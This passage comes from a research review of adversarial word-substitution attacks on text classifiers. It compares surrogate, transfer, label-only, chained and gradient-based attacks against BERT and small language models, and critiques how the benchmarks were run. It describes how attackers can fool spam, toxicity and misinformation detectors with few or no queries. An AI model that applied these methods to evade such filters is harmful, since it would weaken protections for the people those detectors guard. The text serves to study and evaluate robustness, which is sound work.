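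The surrogate is GPT-2 with a single new layer of about 1,000 parameters that predicts the label. GPT-2 also writes the adversarial text. It keeps the first half of the original and generates a new second half, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the attack adjusts GPT-2's internal state in ten small steps, following the gradient that raises the surrogate's error. It then combines the adjusted and unadjusted predictions:

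p(token) ∝ p_original^(1−λ) × p_adjusted^λ, with λ = 0.97

The unadjusted part is there to keep the text fluent.

Q-FAKER's success rate varied widely across eight BERT classifiers. It fooled two detectors of sensitive information on 54.6% and 43.3% of texts, but the two spam filters on only 5.1% and 0.7%. Na and colleagues compare it with attacks limited to ten queries per text, and most of those attacks had success rates close to zero. This is an easy comparison to win, because ten queries are too few for an attack such as TextFooler to finish ranking the words of most texts.

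It is also unclear how much the surrogate contributes. In a test on toxic comments, raising λ, which gives the adjusted predictions more influence, increased the attack's success only slightly. Keeping less of the original text increased it more, but sharply reduced similarity to the original. A classifier may change its answer simply because half the text is new, and the new answer may then be correct.

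*No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that requires even less. In VDBA (Victim Data-based Adversarial Attack), the attacker has only the unlabeled texts they want to alter and some public pretrained models.

One of those models turns each text into a vector, and a clustering algorithm divides the vectors into two groups. The attacker treats the group as a label and trains a surrogate to predict it. They then split each group again and train further surrogates, eight in total. The attacker assumes that a text pushed out of a broad group, such as "roughly positive", will probably also leave the narrower class the victim had assigned it.

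VDBA runs five existing attacks against each of the eight surrogates, which gives up to 40 candidates per text. It discards those that lower the surrogate's confidence by less than 0.35 or have a similarity to the original below 0.85, and scores the rest:

score = 3 × (drop in surrogate's confidence) + similarity

The attacker submits only the candidate with the highest score.

On SST-5, a set of film reviews with five grades of sentiment, VDBA fooled DistilBERT on 52.1% of texts and RoBERTa on 45.0%. On an emotion dataset, the rates were 43.2% and 42.1%. These rates are three to six points higher than those of the best of eight other attacks, which could use up to 35 queries per text. GPT-4o mislabeled 35.4% of the altered SST-5 reviews and 27.7% of the altered emotion texts.

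The choice of tasks helps the attacker, because with five grades of sentiment, a review that moves from "positive" to "very positive" counts as a success. Wang and colleagues also used the SST-5 reviews to attack classifiers trained on other data. The attack succeeded 85.7% of the time against a classifier with 28 emotion classes and 33.8% of the time against one with three sentiment classes. A two-class spam filter might be even harder to fool.

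As with Q-FAKER, the surrogates may matter less than the design implies. With only five texts to cluster, the attack still succeeded against DistilBERT on SST-5 45.3% of the time, down from 52.1%. A model can learn very little about sentiment from five texts, so many of the successes probably come from changes that would disturb almost any classifier. Repeating the attack with surrogates trained on randomly chosen labels would have shown how many successes come from such changes.

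### Finishing the attack on the victim

An adversarial text that fails to transfer may still be a better starting point than the original. Zhang and colleagues use this idea in a hybrid attack. It first attacks the local recurrent network and submits the resulting text to BERT. If the label doesn't flip, the attack continues on BERT from the failed text, using the soft labels that BERT returns. It first tries new replacements at the positions the local attack changed, then moves on to other words. After every 200 texts, it retrains the local network on BERT's outputs.

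Zhang and colleagues added these parts one at a time. The table gives the average number of queries to BERT per text, including failed attempts.

| Version of the attack | IMDB | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack BERT directly | 879 | 332 |
| Submit the surrogate's result first; if it fails, start from the original | 781 | 256 |
| Start from the surrogate's failed result instead | 603 | 261 |
| Also try the surrogate's word positions first | 511 | 235 |
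| Also retrain the surrogate on BERT's answers | 438 | 154 |

The full attack needs about half as many queries as the direct one, with almost the same success rate (99.3% instead of 99.5% on IMDB, and 92.3% instead of 91.1% on SST-2). On IMDB, 11.1% of the texts transferred immediately, which saved 11.1% of the queries. The texts that failed to transfer saved far more, because they gave the attack a better starting point and a list of promising words.

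Retraining is harder to interpret. It raised the transfer rate only from 10.6% to 13.4% on IMDB and to about 26% on the shorter reviews, but it cut queries on SST-2 by a third. Perhaps the failed texts from the retrained surrogate were closer to BERT's boundary, but the experiment doesn't measure this.

Even after these savings, 438 queries is a lot for one review. The direct attack used many queries because it searches many combinations of words, so the same method might save less if it started from an attack that needed fewer.

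### Reusing answers from earlier texts

An attacker can also use what it learned from earlier texts without building a copy of the classifier. BufferSearch keeps a table of every replacement it has tried. If replacing "great" with "grand" lowered the positive score in many earlier reviews, it will probably do so in the next one. The attack needs soft labels because it records how much the score drops each time.

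When BufferSearch meets a word that is already in the table, it sorts the synonyms by their average past effect and takes the one 30% of the way down the list as a benchmark. It then queries only the synonyms that have done significantly better than the benchmark in a standard statistical test, Welch's t-test:

t = (m_c − m_b) / √(s_c²/n_c + s_b²/n_b)

Here m is the average drop in the score, s² is the variance of that drop, and n is the number of past trials, each computed for both a candidate synonym c and the benchmark b. A large t means the candidate's advantage is unlikely to be due to luck.

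BufferSearch uses the same deletion scoring as TextFooler, so it saves queries only when choosing replacements. Lv and colleagues found that it needed 32.6% fewer queries on average. Against BERT, the number fell from 145 to 86 for short film reviews and from 694 to 502 for IMDB reviews. BERT's accuracy under attack was within about one point of its accuracy under TextFooler. The attacker needs no preparatory queries, because the table fills up during attacks they would make anyway. Increasing the history from 1,000 texts to 10,000 helped only slightly.

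Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, also use past answers to rank the words. They fit a logistic regression model to all earlier queries, including failed ones, to predict which queries fool the victim. In the next text, the words with the largest coefficients are ranked first. To choose replacements, the attack takes the direction of the most effective swap so far in word-vector space and tests only synonyms that lie in a similar direction.

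Adding the method to TextFooler reduced the average number of queries from 1,134 to 404 on IMDB and from 357 to 188 on AG News, with about the same success. The new ranking alone reduced the IMDB average to 430, which is surprising because ranking takes less than a fifth of TextFooler's queries and the attack had to change more words (8.7% instead of 6.1%). Some other setting may have differed too. Li and Yang also report a drop from 6,493 queries to 212 for a genetic attack, but they took the higher figure from another paper and changed the attack's population size and number of generations.

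An attacker can go further and use reinforcement learning to train a model that makes the changes itself, rewarding it when the victim's answer moves in the direction the attacker wants. *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (Vijayaraghavan and Roy, 2019) applied this method to IMDB reviews and AG News. XARELLO, a 2024 attack on misinformation detectors, learns from its successes and failures against one victim and applies the results to new texts. The training queries count toward N, so this approach suits an attacker who targets the same classifier over a long period with many texts.

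*CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), which uses language models to attack misinformation detectors, argues that reinforcement learning is a poor fit for this task. Some reinforcement learning methods need examples of successful attacks to learn from, which the attacker doesn't have yet. They also need frequent rewards, but a detector that returns only labels returns the same one for nearly every early attempt. The objection is weaker if the detector returns scores.

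### OASIS: reusing an order of attacks

Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, reuse the order in which to try different attacks, which is more general than reusing words. Label-only attacks search in different ways and succeed on partly different texts, so a second attack can sometimes flip the label of a text on which the first failed.

OASIS builds chains of three attacks from a pool of seven. Earlier sections covered five of these attacks (TextHoaxer, TextHacker, SSPAttack, HQA-Attack and LimeAttack). The other two are LeapAttack, which estimates a direction toward the decision boundary, and VIWHard, which uses a local surrogate to find important words and a language model to suggest replacements. Each attack in a chain starts from the original text and can use what remains of a shared budget of 1,000 queries. The chain stops at the first text that flips the label, changes at most 10%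 of the words and has a similarity of at least 0.9.

The attacker searches for a good chain entirely on their own computer, using BERT as the local model and 100 short film reviews as test texts. A genetic algorithm called NSGA-II starts with 30 random chains. It makes new ones by joining the beginning of one chain to attacks from another, and sometimes swaps or replaces an attack. Over ten generations, it favors chains that succeed often and change few words. It produces a set of chains that balance these two goals differently.

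To choose one, OASIS places each chain on a graph of success rate and perturbation rate, both rescaled. It marks an ideal point, which combines the best values of both found in the set, and a worst point, which combines the poorest. It picks the chain with the highest value of

d_worst / (d_ideal + d_worst)

where the two terms are the chain's distances from those points. The winner was HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. The attacker uses this chain against every victim without searching again, so preparation takes no queries to the victim.

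The search method is more complicated than the problem requires. Chen and colleagues call it impractical to test every possible chain, but seven attacks allow only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 chains of three. If each generation adds 30 chains, as is usual, the genetic algorithm makes up to 330 evaluations, including repeats. Another method may take even less computation. Since every attack starts from the original text, the attacker could run each one once per review, record when it succeeded, and use the records to work out how most chains would have performed.

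The next table compares the chosen chain with others on a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba. Chen and colleagues assembled two of the chains by hand, one from the three attacks that did best individually on the local reviews and one at random. The last two chains come from simpler versions of the search.

| How the chain was chosen | Order | Success, SST-2 | Success, Yahoo questions |
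|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | HQA-Attack, VIWHard, TextHacker | 42.0% | 56.5% |
| Three best single attacks | HQA-Attack, TextHoaxer, SSPAttack | 40.1% | 49.5% |
| At random | SSPAttack, LimeAttack, VIWHard | 34.5% | 42.6% |
| Search for success rate only | VIWHard, HQA-Attack, TextHoaxer | 40.8% | 27.3% |
| Random search for both goals | VIWHard, TextHoaxer, SSPAttack | 41.2% | 28.1% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage over the three best single attacks to the fact that those three tend to succeed on the same reviews, so the second and third add little. VIWHard and TextHacker are weaker alone, but the researchers say they cover more of the texts that HQA-Attack misses.

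The Yahoo figures don't fit this explanation well. In the main comparison, HQA-Attack alone succeeded on 55.8% of the questions, so the other two attacks in the OASIS chain added less than a point. The hand-made chain of the three best attacks also begins with HQA-Attack and gives it first use of the full budget, so it should do at least as well as HQA-Attack alone, but it scored 49.5%. With 1,000 test texts and three runs, a six-point gap is too large to be chance. The two tests probably differed in some other way, which makes OASIS's seven-point advantage over the hand-made chain doubtful. Its two-point advantage on SST-2 is small but doesn't have this problem.

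Results on the short local reviews may also be poor predictors of results on longer texts such as the Yahoo questions. A weak first attack can fail on a short review and still leave enough queries for the next attack, but on a long question it may use up most of the budget. This could be why both chains that begin with VIWHard did well on SST-2 and badly on Yahoo. Estimates from 100 reviews are also rough. A success rate of 40% has a standard error of about five points, which is more than the difference between most of these chains on SST-2.

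## How do cost and success compare with white-box and black-box attacks?

OASIS fooled a fine-tuned language model on 42% of SST-2 reviews with 1,000 queries per text, and LBA fooled BERT on 91% of short film reviews with 50. The experiments used different victim models and limits on how much an attack could change the text, so these figures don't show that LBA is the better attack. The same problem affects most comparisons between attacks with different levels of access.

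### How white-box attacks use gradients

*HotFlip* (2017) describes a white-box attack on a classifier that reads text one character at a time. The model receives each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which character it is. The gradient therefore has an entry for every character that could stand at each position. If gᵢ(a) is the entry for character a at position i, the estimated rise in the model's error from replacing a with b is

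gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a)

A white-box attacker can estimate the effect of every possible swap with one run of the model and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. The same method works for words. A 20-word review with 50 candidates per word has 1,000 possible swaps, and an attacker with only soft labels would need a query to test each one. But the gradient estimates can be wrong, because a gradient describes very small changes and replacing a word is a large one.

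GBDA, the attack in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), searches for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. Every position has a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The attack uses Gumbel-softmax samples, as Xu and colleagues did to train their generator, so that gradients can adjust these probabilities. It can also penalize texts that are clumsy or stray from the original meaning. The method needs a lot of memory. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so a 20-token review has about 600,000 probabilities. The method can replace tokens but can't insert or delete them.

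Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, reduce the number of choices by letting a language model suggest a short list of candidates for each position. The attack then has two sets of variables. The switch zᵢ is 1 if the attack replaces token i and 0 if it doesn't, and uᵢⱼ is 1 if candidate j is the replacement. At most k switches can be on:

Σ zᵢ ≤ k and Σⱼ uᵢⱼ = 1

During the search, the variables can take any value between 0 and 1, which allows gradients to adjust them. To get an actual text, the attack draws random yes-or-no choices based on those values. It tries to minimize

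max(Z_y − max Z_y′, 0)

where Z_y is the model's raw score for the original class and the inner maximum is over all the other classes. This quantity falls to zero as soon as another class takes the lead. The search can then concentrate on a second goal, which is to make the text more fluent.

Hou and colleagues compared six attacks on SST-2, using each against an ordinary BERT classifier and one hardened by adding adversarial texts from TextFooler to its training data. BERT-Attack and BAE are soft-label attacks that take their candidates from a language model. The Bayesian attack is a soft-label method from 2022 designed to use fewer queries. Lower perplexity indicates more fluent text.

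| Attack | Access | Success, ordinary BERT | Success, hardened BERT | Perplexity, ordinary BERT | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Soft labels | 82.8% | 43.6% | 431 | 1.03 |
| BERT-Attack | Soft labels | 86.4% | 76.4% | 411 | 1.69 |
| BAE | Soft labels | 86.6% | 77.5% | 287 | 1.15 |
| Bayesian attack | Soft labels | 86.0% | 65.8% | 421 | 9.41 |
| GBDA | White-box | 85.7% | 79.7% | 314 | 11.44 |
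| TextGrad | White-box | 93.5% | 81.8% | 266 | 3.65 |

TextGrad beat the best soft-label attack by seven points on the ordinary model and four on the hardened one. GBDA also had white-box access but did slightly worse than three of the four soft-label attacks on the ordinary model, so this access helps only if the attack uses it well. Part of TextGrad's lead may also come from its candidate lists, which differ from those of the other attacks. TextFooler uses synonyms from word vectors, and GBDA can choose any token in the vocabulary.

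The white-box attacks took longer than most of the others. The Bayesian attack took nine times as long as TextFooler, so an attack designed to save queries can take much more computing time.

### What a gradient is worth when everything else stays the same

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) isolates one use of the gradient by comparing ways of searching for an adversarial text within a fixed search space. The search space is the set of altered texts an attack may consider, and it depends on the source of replacement words and the constraints. For a text of W words with T replacements each, it contains up to (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts.

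Three of their attacks differ only in how they order the words. One orders them by deletion score, one by the size of each word's gradient, and one at random. All three then use soft labels to choose replacements. The table gives the success rate against BERT, followed by the average number of queries.

| Texts | Source of replacements | Deletion | Gradient | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | Word vectors | 33.7% (189) | 33.2% (55) | 29.9% (61) |
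| Yelp reviews | HowNet | 91.9% (364) | 77.6% (189) | 72.3% (279) |
| Yelp reviews | WordNet | 54.3% (238) | 53.7% (94) | 53.9% (118) |
| Short film reviews | Word vectors | 17.0% (29) | 19.8% (14) | 17.6% (12) |
| Short film reviews | HowNet | 53.6% (59) | 56.6% (46) | 48.8% (49) |
| Short film reviews | WordNet | 54.0% (40) | 53.4% (24) | 53.4% (24) |

Using the gradient saved 134 to 175 queries per Yelp review and 13 to 16 per short review, which is roughly the one query per word that deletion scoring uses. It didn't make the attack much more successful, and with HowNet, a dictionary database, it lowered success on Yelp by 14 points. This may be because the size of a gradient shows how sensitive the model is to a word, but not whether the available replacements push the score in the right direction.

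Changing the search space affected success much more than any change of search method did. Deletion scoring succeeded on 33.7% of Yelp reviews with one set of replacements and constraints and on 91.9% with another. Particle swarm optimization, which improves a population of texts over many rounds, used the most queries. With word vectors, it raised success on Yelp from deletion scoring's 33.7% to 47.2%, but it needed 20,279 queries instead of 189.

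Maheshwary and colleagues ran their attack, which ranks words by attention and hashing, in the search spaces of four older attacks. Its success rate against BERT on IMDB reviews ranged from 71.1% to 98.4% across these spaces. The spaces with the highest and lowest rates both used counter-fitted synonyms and differed mainly in how the attack filtered those synonyms.

When attacks searched the same space, using far more queries gained little. The particle swarm attack used 81,351 queries per IMDB review and succeeded 99.0% of the time, while the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues used 737 and succeeded 97.4% of the time. The genetic attack used 21 times as many queries as theirs but succeeded less often (66.3% compared with 71.1%).

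### The levels of access side by side

The next table covers the range from full access to no queries. The victim is always BERT, and the texts are Yelp reviews except in the first row, which uses SST-2.

| Access | Attack | Queries per text | Attacker's other computation | Success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | TextGrad | No limit | Repeated backward passes, 3.65 seconds in total | 93.5% | Not given (perplexity instead) |
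| Soft labels, ample queries | Particle swarm | 73,307 on average | Similarity checks | 93.2% | 10.8% |
| Soft labels, hundreds of queries | Attention and hashing | 554 on average | Attention network and sentence encoder | 91.6% | 7.8% |
| Soft labels, few queries | TextFooler | At most 200 | Similarity checks | 32.2% | 7.7% |
| Hard labels, few queries | LBA | At most 200 | Sentence encoder, GPT-2 and grammar checker for each proposal | 97.1% | 8.2% |
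| Hard labels, few queries | PivotAttack | At most 100 | Similarity checks | 9.7% | 1.0% |
| No queries | Transfer from a recurrent network | 0 | About 314 runs of the local network | 6.8% | 9.0% |

Only two pairs of rows can be compared directly. The particle swarm attack and the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues used the same search space, and TextFooler and LBA were tested on the same texts with the same budget. The other rows differ in other conditions as well as in access to the model.

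The last row comes from a test by Lv and colleagues, who altered reviews to fool a recurrent network and then gave them to BERT. Success rates for such transfer attacks vary widely. On IMDB, their procedure succeeded about 10% of the time, whereas Maheshwary and colleagues found that 20 to 23% of texts transferred between BERT and a recurrent network. SEP-Attack reached 93.0% on Yelp with up to ten submissions per text.

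### Why label-only attacks beat TextFooler on a small budget

Surprisingly, LBA, which uses only labels, succeeded three times as often in the table as TextFooler, which uses scores. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern on all four datasets. They gave each attack three budgets and also tested TextBugger, a soft-label attack that combines misspellings with word replacements. Each cell below gives the success rates against BERT from the smallest budget to the largest.

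| Texts | Queries allowed | TextFooler | TextBugger | Label-only attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50, 100, 150 | 13.7%, 51.9%, 73.2% | 32.6%, 58.9%, 63.3% | 90.7%, 93.6%, 94.6% |
| AG News | 100, 200, 300 | 16.1%, 36.2%, 55.9% | 23.9%, 45.6%, 56.8% | 78.0%, 86.0%, 87.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 200, 400, 600 | 32.2%, 63.0%, 80.1% | 38.4%, 63.2%, 76.4% | 97.1%, 99.4%, 99.6% |
| IMDB reviews | 400, 700, 1,000 | 40.3%, 66.0%, 75.0% | 44.8%, 69.8%, 76.1% | 87.3%, 88.8%, 93.3% |

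The five label-only attacks (HLBB, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack, HQA-Attack and LBA) share one column because they all start by substituting random synonyms, and that step determines whether they succeed. The column therefore measures how easily random synonyms can fool BERT, not how good each attack is. More queries probably help because they allow more attempts at that first step.

TextFooler has to rank a text's words before it can change any of them, and the smallest query budgets are only about half the number of queries it needs on average. The largest budgets exceed that average by 18% to 48% but are still too small for many texts, because some need far more queries than the average.

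Despite these results, scores are at least as useful to an attacker as labels, because anyone who receives scores can ignore them and run a label-only attack. In this comparison, a random start flipped labels faster than TextFooler's search. Guo and colleagues didn't test an attack that starts randomly and then uses scores to repair the text. Such a test would show how much the scores help.

Suya and colleagues found a similar result for images. They adapted a strong attack to a setting where the attacker sees only the top confidence score, and allowed it 100,000 queries. An attack that used only the predicted label mostly did better. They take this as a sign that researchers have not yet learned to use the score well.

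The five label-only attacks differ in how much of the text they change. On Yelp with 200 queries, HLBB changed 34.2% of the words, TextHoaxer 17.2% and LBA 8.2%. With 600 queries, these figures fell to 20.2%, 11.3% and 6.6%. TextFooler's average instead rose, from 7.7% to 8.3% on Yelp and from 6.3% to 14.4% on AG News, because the larger budget let it change the classifier's label on more difficult texts. Guo and colleagues therefore leave out attacks with much lower success rates when they compare text quality.

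With 600 queries on Yelp, LBA succeeded on 99.6% of the reviews, compared with 80.1% for TextFooler. LBA also changed fewer words on average, even though its average includes the difficult texts.

### What happens when attacks may change only a few words?

Liang and colleagues report much lower success rates than Guo and colleagues for some of the same attacks. At 100 queries on short film reviews, TextHoaxer's success rate against BERT was 93.6% in Guo's tests and 37.0% in Liang's. LeapAttack's rates were 93.6% and 37.6%. PivotAttack had the highest success rate in Liang's tests, at 47.5%.

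The main reason is probably the limit on changed words. Guo and colleagues state no limit, and in their tests TextHoaxer changed 16.9% of the words, or three to four words in a 20-word review. Liang and colleagues set a base limit of 10%, which allows one change in an 18-word review, and in their tests TextHoaxer changed 4.9% of the words. LBA changed 12.4% of the words in short reviews at this budget, so on average it would also exceed that limit.

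The exact limit for PivotAttack is unclear. It may change a share h of the words, where

h = min(h_max, 0.1 + remaining queries / number of words)

With 20 queries left on a 133-word Yelp review, the second term is 0.25. On an 18-word review it is 1.21, which would allow the attack to change every word. So h_max often sets the limit in practice, but the paper's list of settings doesn't include its value. PivotAttack changed only 5.9% of the words in short reviews on average, so most of its successes probably changed a single word.

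On Yelp, PivotAttack's success rate against BERT was 9.7%, and TextHoaxer's was 5.8%. A 10% limit allows 13 changes in a review of average length, but the successful attacks changed only one to five words on average. The query budget probably matters more than the limit here, since 100 queries are too few to undo most of the changes from a random start in a long review. With 200 queries, LBA changed an average of 8.2% of the words on Yelp, so many of its texts would presumably meet the 10% limit. But neither paper tests the other's attack, so their results don't show which is better under a strict limit.

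Chen and colleagues, whose research group also produced PivotAttack, tested every attack under the limits they set for OASIS (at most 1,000 queries, at most 10% of the words changed and a similarity of at least 0.9). The table compares the two sets of results for DistilBERT.

| Attack | Yelp, 100 queries | Yelp, 1,000 queries | SST-2, 100 queries | SST-2, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextHoaxer | 7.0% | 63.8% | 20.0% | 36.6% |
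| LeapAttack | 7.6% | 52.0% | 25.9% | 18.7% |
| TextHacker | 8.0% | 19.0% | 27.1% | 15.1% |
| LimeAttack | 8.0% | 19.0% | 27.8% | 31.6% |
| VIWHard | 6.7% | 12.5% | 27.6% | 25.8% |
| PivotAttack | 8.6% | Not tested | 32.4% | Not tested |
| HQA-Attack | Not tested | 73.9% | Not tested | 43.8% |
| OASIS | Not tested | 75.1% | Not tested | 44.8% |

The ranking of attacks at one query budget is a poor guide to their ranking at another. On Yelp, raising the budget from 100 to 1,000 queries multiplied TextHoaxer's success rate by nine. LimeAttack's success rate was slightly higher than TextHoaxer's at 100 queries but 45 percentage points lower at 1,000. Attacks that start with random changes benefit more from extra queries because they have more changes to undo.

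On SST-2, three attacks did worse with ten times as many queries. The similarity requirement probably explains this, since replacing one word changes a short sentence much more than a long review. In Guo and colleagues' tests, even LBA's texts averaged only 0.87 similarity on short film reviews with 150 queries, compared with 0.94 on Yelp with 600. If the two studies measured similarity in the same way, many of LBA's short texts would fail a 0.9 threshold.

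OASIS adds only about one point to HQA-Attack on each dataset in this table, but it helps more against some other victim models. Against a convolutional network on SST-2, the chain succeeded on 52.3% of reviews, compared with 36.5% for HQA-Attack alone.

### Errors that the victim makes without an attack

The PivotAttack results have another complication. In all of the text-classification tests by Liang and colleagues, every attack's success rate is higher than the victim's original error rate. This suggests that they counted texts the victim had already mislabeled as successes, although the paper doesn't say so directly. If they did, and e is the original error rate, a reported success rate s corresponds to a rate on correctly labeled texts of

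(s − e) / (1 − e)

Chen and colleagues count only texts that the victim originally labeled correctly. By that count, PivotAttack's 9.7% would become 6.4%, because BERT mislabeled 3.5% of the Yelp reviews before any attack, and TextHoaxer's 7.0% against DistilBERT would become 3.4%. The jump to 63.8% may therefore be larger than it looks.

The correction matters most for language models that classify poorly.

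### Language models as classifiers

A developer can turn a language model into a classifier by asking it for a label. In the zero-shot setting, the model gets instructions but no training for the task, while fine-tuning trains it on labeled examples. Liang and colleagues attacked two small models, Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. The last column below applies the correction to PivotAttack's success rates at 100 queries.

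| Victim | Texts | Accuracy before attack | Reported success | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | Yelp | 81.7% | 39.8% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | Short film reviews | 71.5% | 62.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | Yahoo questions | 19.6% | 88.7% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | Yelp | 89.0% | 16.1% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | Short film reviews | 79.7% | 44.1% | 29.9% |
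| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | Yahoo questions | 23.7% | 93.5% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | Yelp | 98.3% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | Short film reviews | 97.0% | 32.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | Yahoo questions | 64.0% | 46.2% | 15.9% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the zero-shot models are highly vulnerable and that fine-tuned Qwen2.5 is more robust. The correction weakens the second conclusion. On short film reviews, fine-tuning lowers the reported rate from 44.1% to 32.1%, but the corrected rate is 30% both before and after. Fine-tuning made the model more accurate on these reviews without making its correct answers harder to change.

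The results at 1,000 queries also don't show a consistent benefit. OASIS succeeded more often against zero-shot Qwen2.5 on SST-2 (48.7% compared with 42.0%) and AG News (60.4% and 41.2%), but more often against the fine-tuned version on Yahoo questions (56.5% compared with 51.5%) and Yelp (64.2% and 40.1%). The best single attack also depended on the version. On Yelp, HQA-Attack succeeded on 61.3% of reviews against the fine-tuned version and 16.1% against the zero-shot one, while LimeAttack succeeded on 16.2% and 38.3%. The reason for this reversal is unclear.

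The two papers disagree most about LimeAttack on Yahoo questions. Liang and colleagues report 92.7% success against zero-shot Qwen2.5 with 100 queries. Chen and colleagues report 49.4% against the same model with 1,000 queries, although a larger query budget should not halve an attack's success.

Counting errors the model made without an attack explains about half of the gap. The model mislabeled 76.3% of the questions this way, so the corrected rate is 69.2%. The similarity requirement probably explains little of the remaining 20 points, because LimeAttack changed only about 2.5% of the words in these long texts. For TextHacker, the corrected rate is 70.9% at 100 queries, compared with 14.2% at 1,000, so the unexplained gap is even larger.

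The corrected rate for LimeAttack is also hard to believe, since ranking the words of an average question would use up all 100 queries. Zero-shot Qwen2.5 is barely usable on this ten-class task, and a different prompt could change which questions it classifies correctly and how confidently. The Yahoo results for this model are therefore weak evidence about any of the attacks.

Guo and colleagues used their smallest budgets to attack larger models. The table gives the success rate of the shared random start and the proportion of words that LBA changed.

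| Victim | Short film reviews, 50 queries | Words changed | Yelp, 200 queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7% | 14.0% | 97.1% | 8.2% |
| Vicuna (7 billion parameters) | 96.6% | 11.4% | 74.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 89.6% | 14.9% | 63.1% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 19.8% | 50.7% | 22.3% |

GPT-4o was the hardest model to fool, and LBA had to change about one word in five to fool it. All three language models were much more robust than BERT on Yelp, perhaps because replacing a few words with random synonyms leaves plenty of other evidence in a long review. It is unclear whether the strongest model was really GPT-4o. It appears under that name in the results, but as "GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20", the name of a small text-to-speech model, in the description of the experiment. The experiment may have used GPT-4o mini.

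None of these three 2026 papers tests a model released that year. Gemma 3 dates from early 2025 and Llama 2 from 2023, and all the language models except GPT-4o are small. The results show that using a language model doesn't make a classifier immune to synonym attacks, but not how often the attacks would fool a current large model.

### What a sound comparison would hold fixed

Yoo and colleagues argue that comparisons of search methods must use the same search space and query budget. Many papers introduce a new search method along with new replacements or constraints, so readers can't tell which change improved the results. Jin and colleagues, for example, compared TextFooler with a genetic attack that filtered its texts differently. Yoo and colleagues also criticize an earlier attack based on Metropolis–Hastings sampling, the method behind LBA, because its comparison omitted the constraints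 that the rival attack had to meet, and they couldn't reproduce its results.

Attacks should be compared on the same trained model, not just the same architecture. DistilBERT is usually a little less accurate than BERT, but Liang and colleagues report 97.6% accuracy for DistilBERT on short film reviews and 85.0% for BERT. Their DistilBERT may have been trained on some of the test reviews, in which case its resistance to attack on those reviews would not be typical.

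Attacks with the same name can also differ between papers. Against BERT on IMDB, TextFooler needed an average of 1,130 queries in the tests by Maheshwary and colleagues but 694 in those by Lv and colleagues. PWWS, an older attack that uses WordNet, needed 1,584 in the first study and 3,241 in the second. A more robust victim model would have raised both attacks' query counts, so the two studies must have run at least one of the attacks differently.

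The attackers should also have the same resources. Suya and colleagues gave surrogate models to an older image attack and found that it could then beat a newer attack that had been reported as better. They recommend comparing what attacks achieve in a fixed time, because some can complete many more steps than others. For text, this would include the time LBA spends running GPT-2 and a grammar checker on every proposal, which a query count leaves out.

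A useful measure of success would be the share of all correctly classified texts that an attack causes the classifier to mislabel, with fixed limits on queries and changed words and a fixed minimum similarity to the original. Failed attempts and excessive rewrites would both lower this score. Researchers would need to repeat the test with several sets of limits, because the ranking of attacks can depend on them. Yoo and colleagues found that attacks that rank words first usually do best with few queries, but that slower searches do better when more queries are allowed.

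Their benchmark comes closest to meeting these conditions, but its white-box version uses gradients only to rank words, and it includes no hard-label attacks. A full test would run TextGrad, a soft-label attack, LBA, PivotAttack and a transfer attack against the same BERT model with the same candidate words. It would also include a soft-label attack with a random start, to separate the effect of scores from the effect of a good starting point.

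## Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

The success rates in the last section count changed labels, but a changed label is an error only if readers would still choose the original one. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from TextFooler's attack on BERT. The original review says a film's makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". In the altered version, they deliver "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changes from positive to negative, but many readers would also call the altered review negative, which would make the new label correct.

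Other changes keep the meaning. In "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", replacing "film" with "films" makes BERT label the review positive, although the review still tells people not to see the film. An automatic success rate counts both examples as successes.

Researchers can tell such cases apart by asking people, but the result depends on the question. They might ask readers to label the altered text, say whether its meaning has changed, or guess whether a computer altered it. Only the label determines whether the text is adversarial. The other two answers matter to an attacker who also has to convince human readers.

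### Human tests of TextFooler

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and an older genetic attack, both of which use soft labels, without a tight query limit. They took 100 successful texts for each attack and dataset and collected ten ratings of each text. Raters saw the original and altered versions side by side and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

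*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the genetic attack, had reported better results. It found that people still classified the altered texts correctly and considered them similar to the originals. Both findings could be right, since a review can lose some of its meaning and remain clearly positive. Morris and colleagues also warn against asking how "similar" two texts are, because people tend to call texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning differs.

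In another test, judges read short reviews of films, some real and some altered, in random order. They marked 57% of TextFooler's texts as computer-altered, but also 19% of the real ones.

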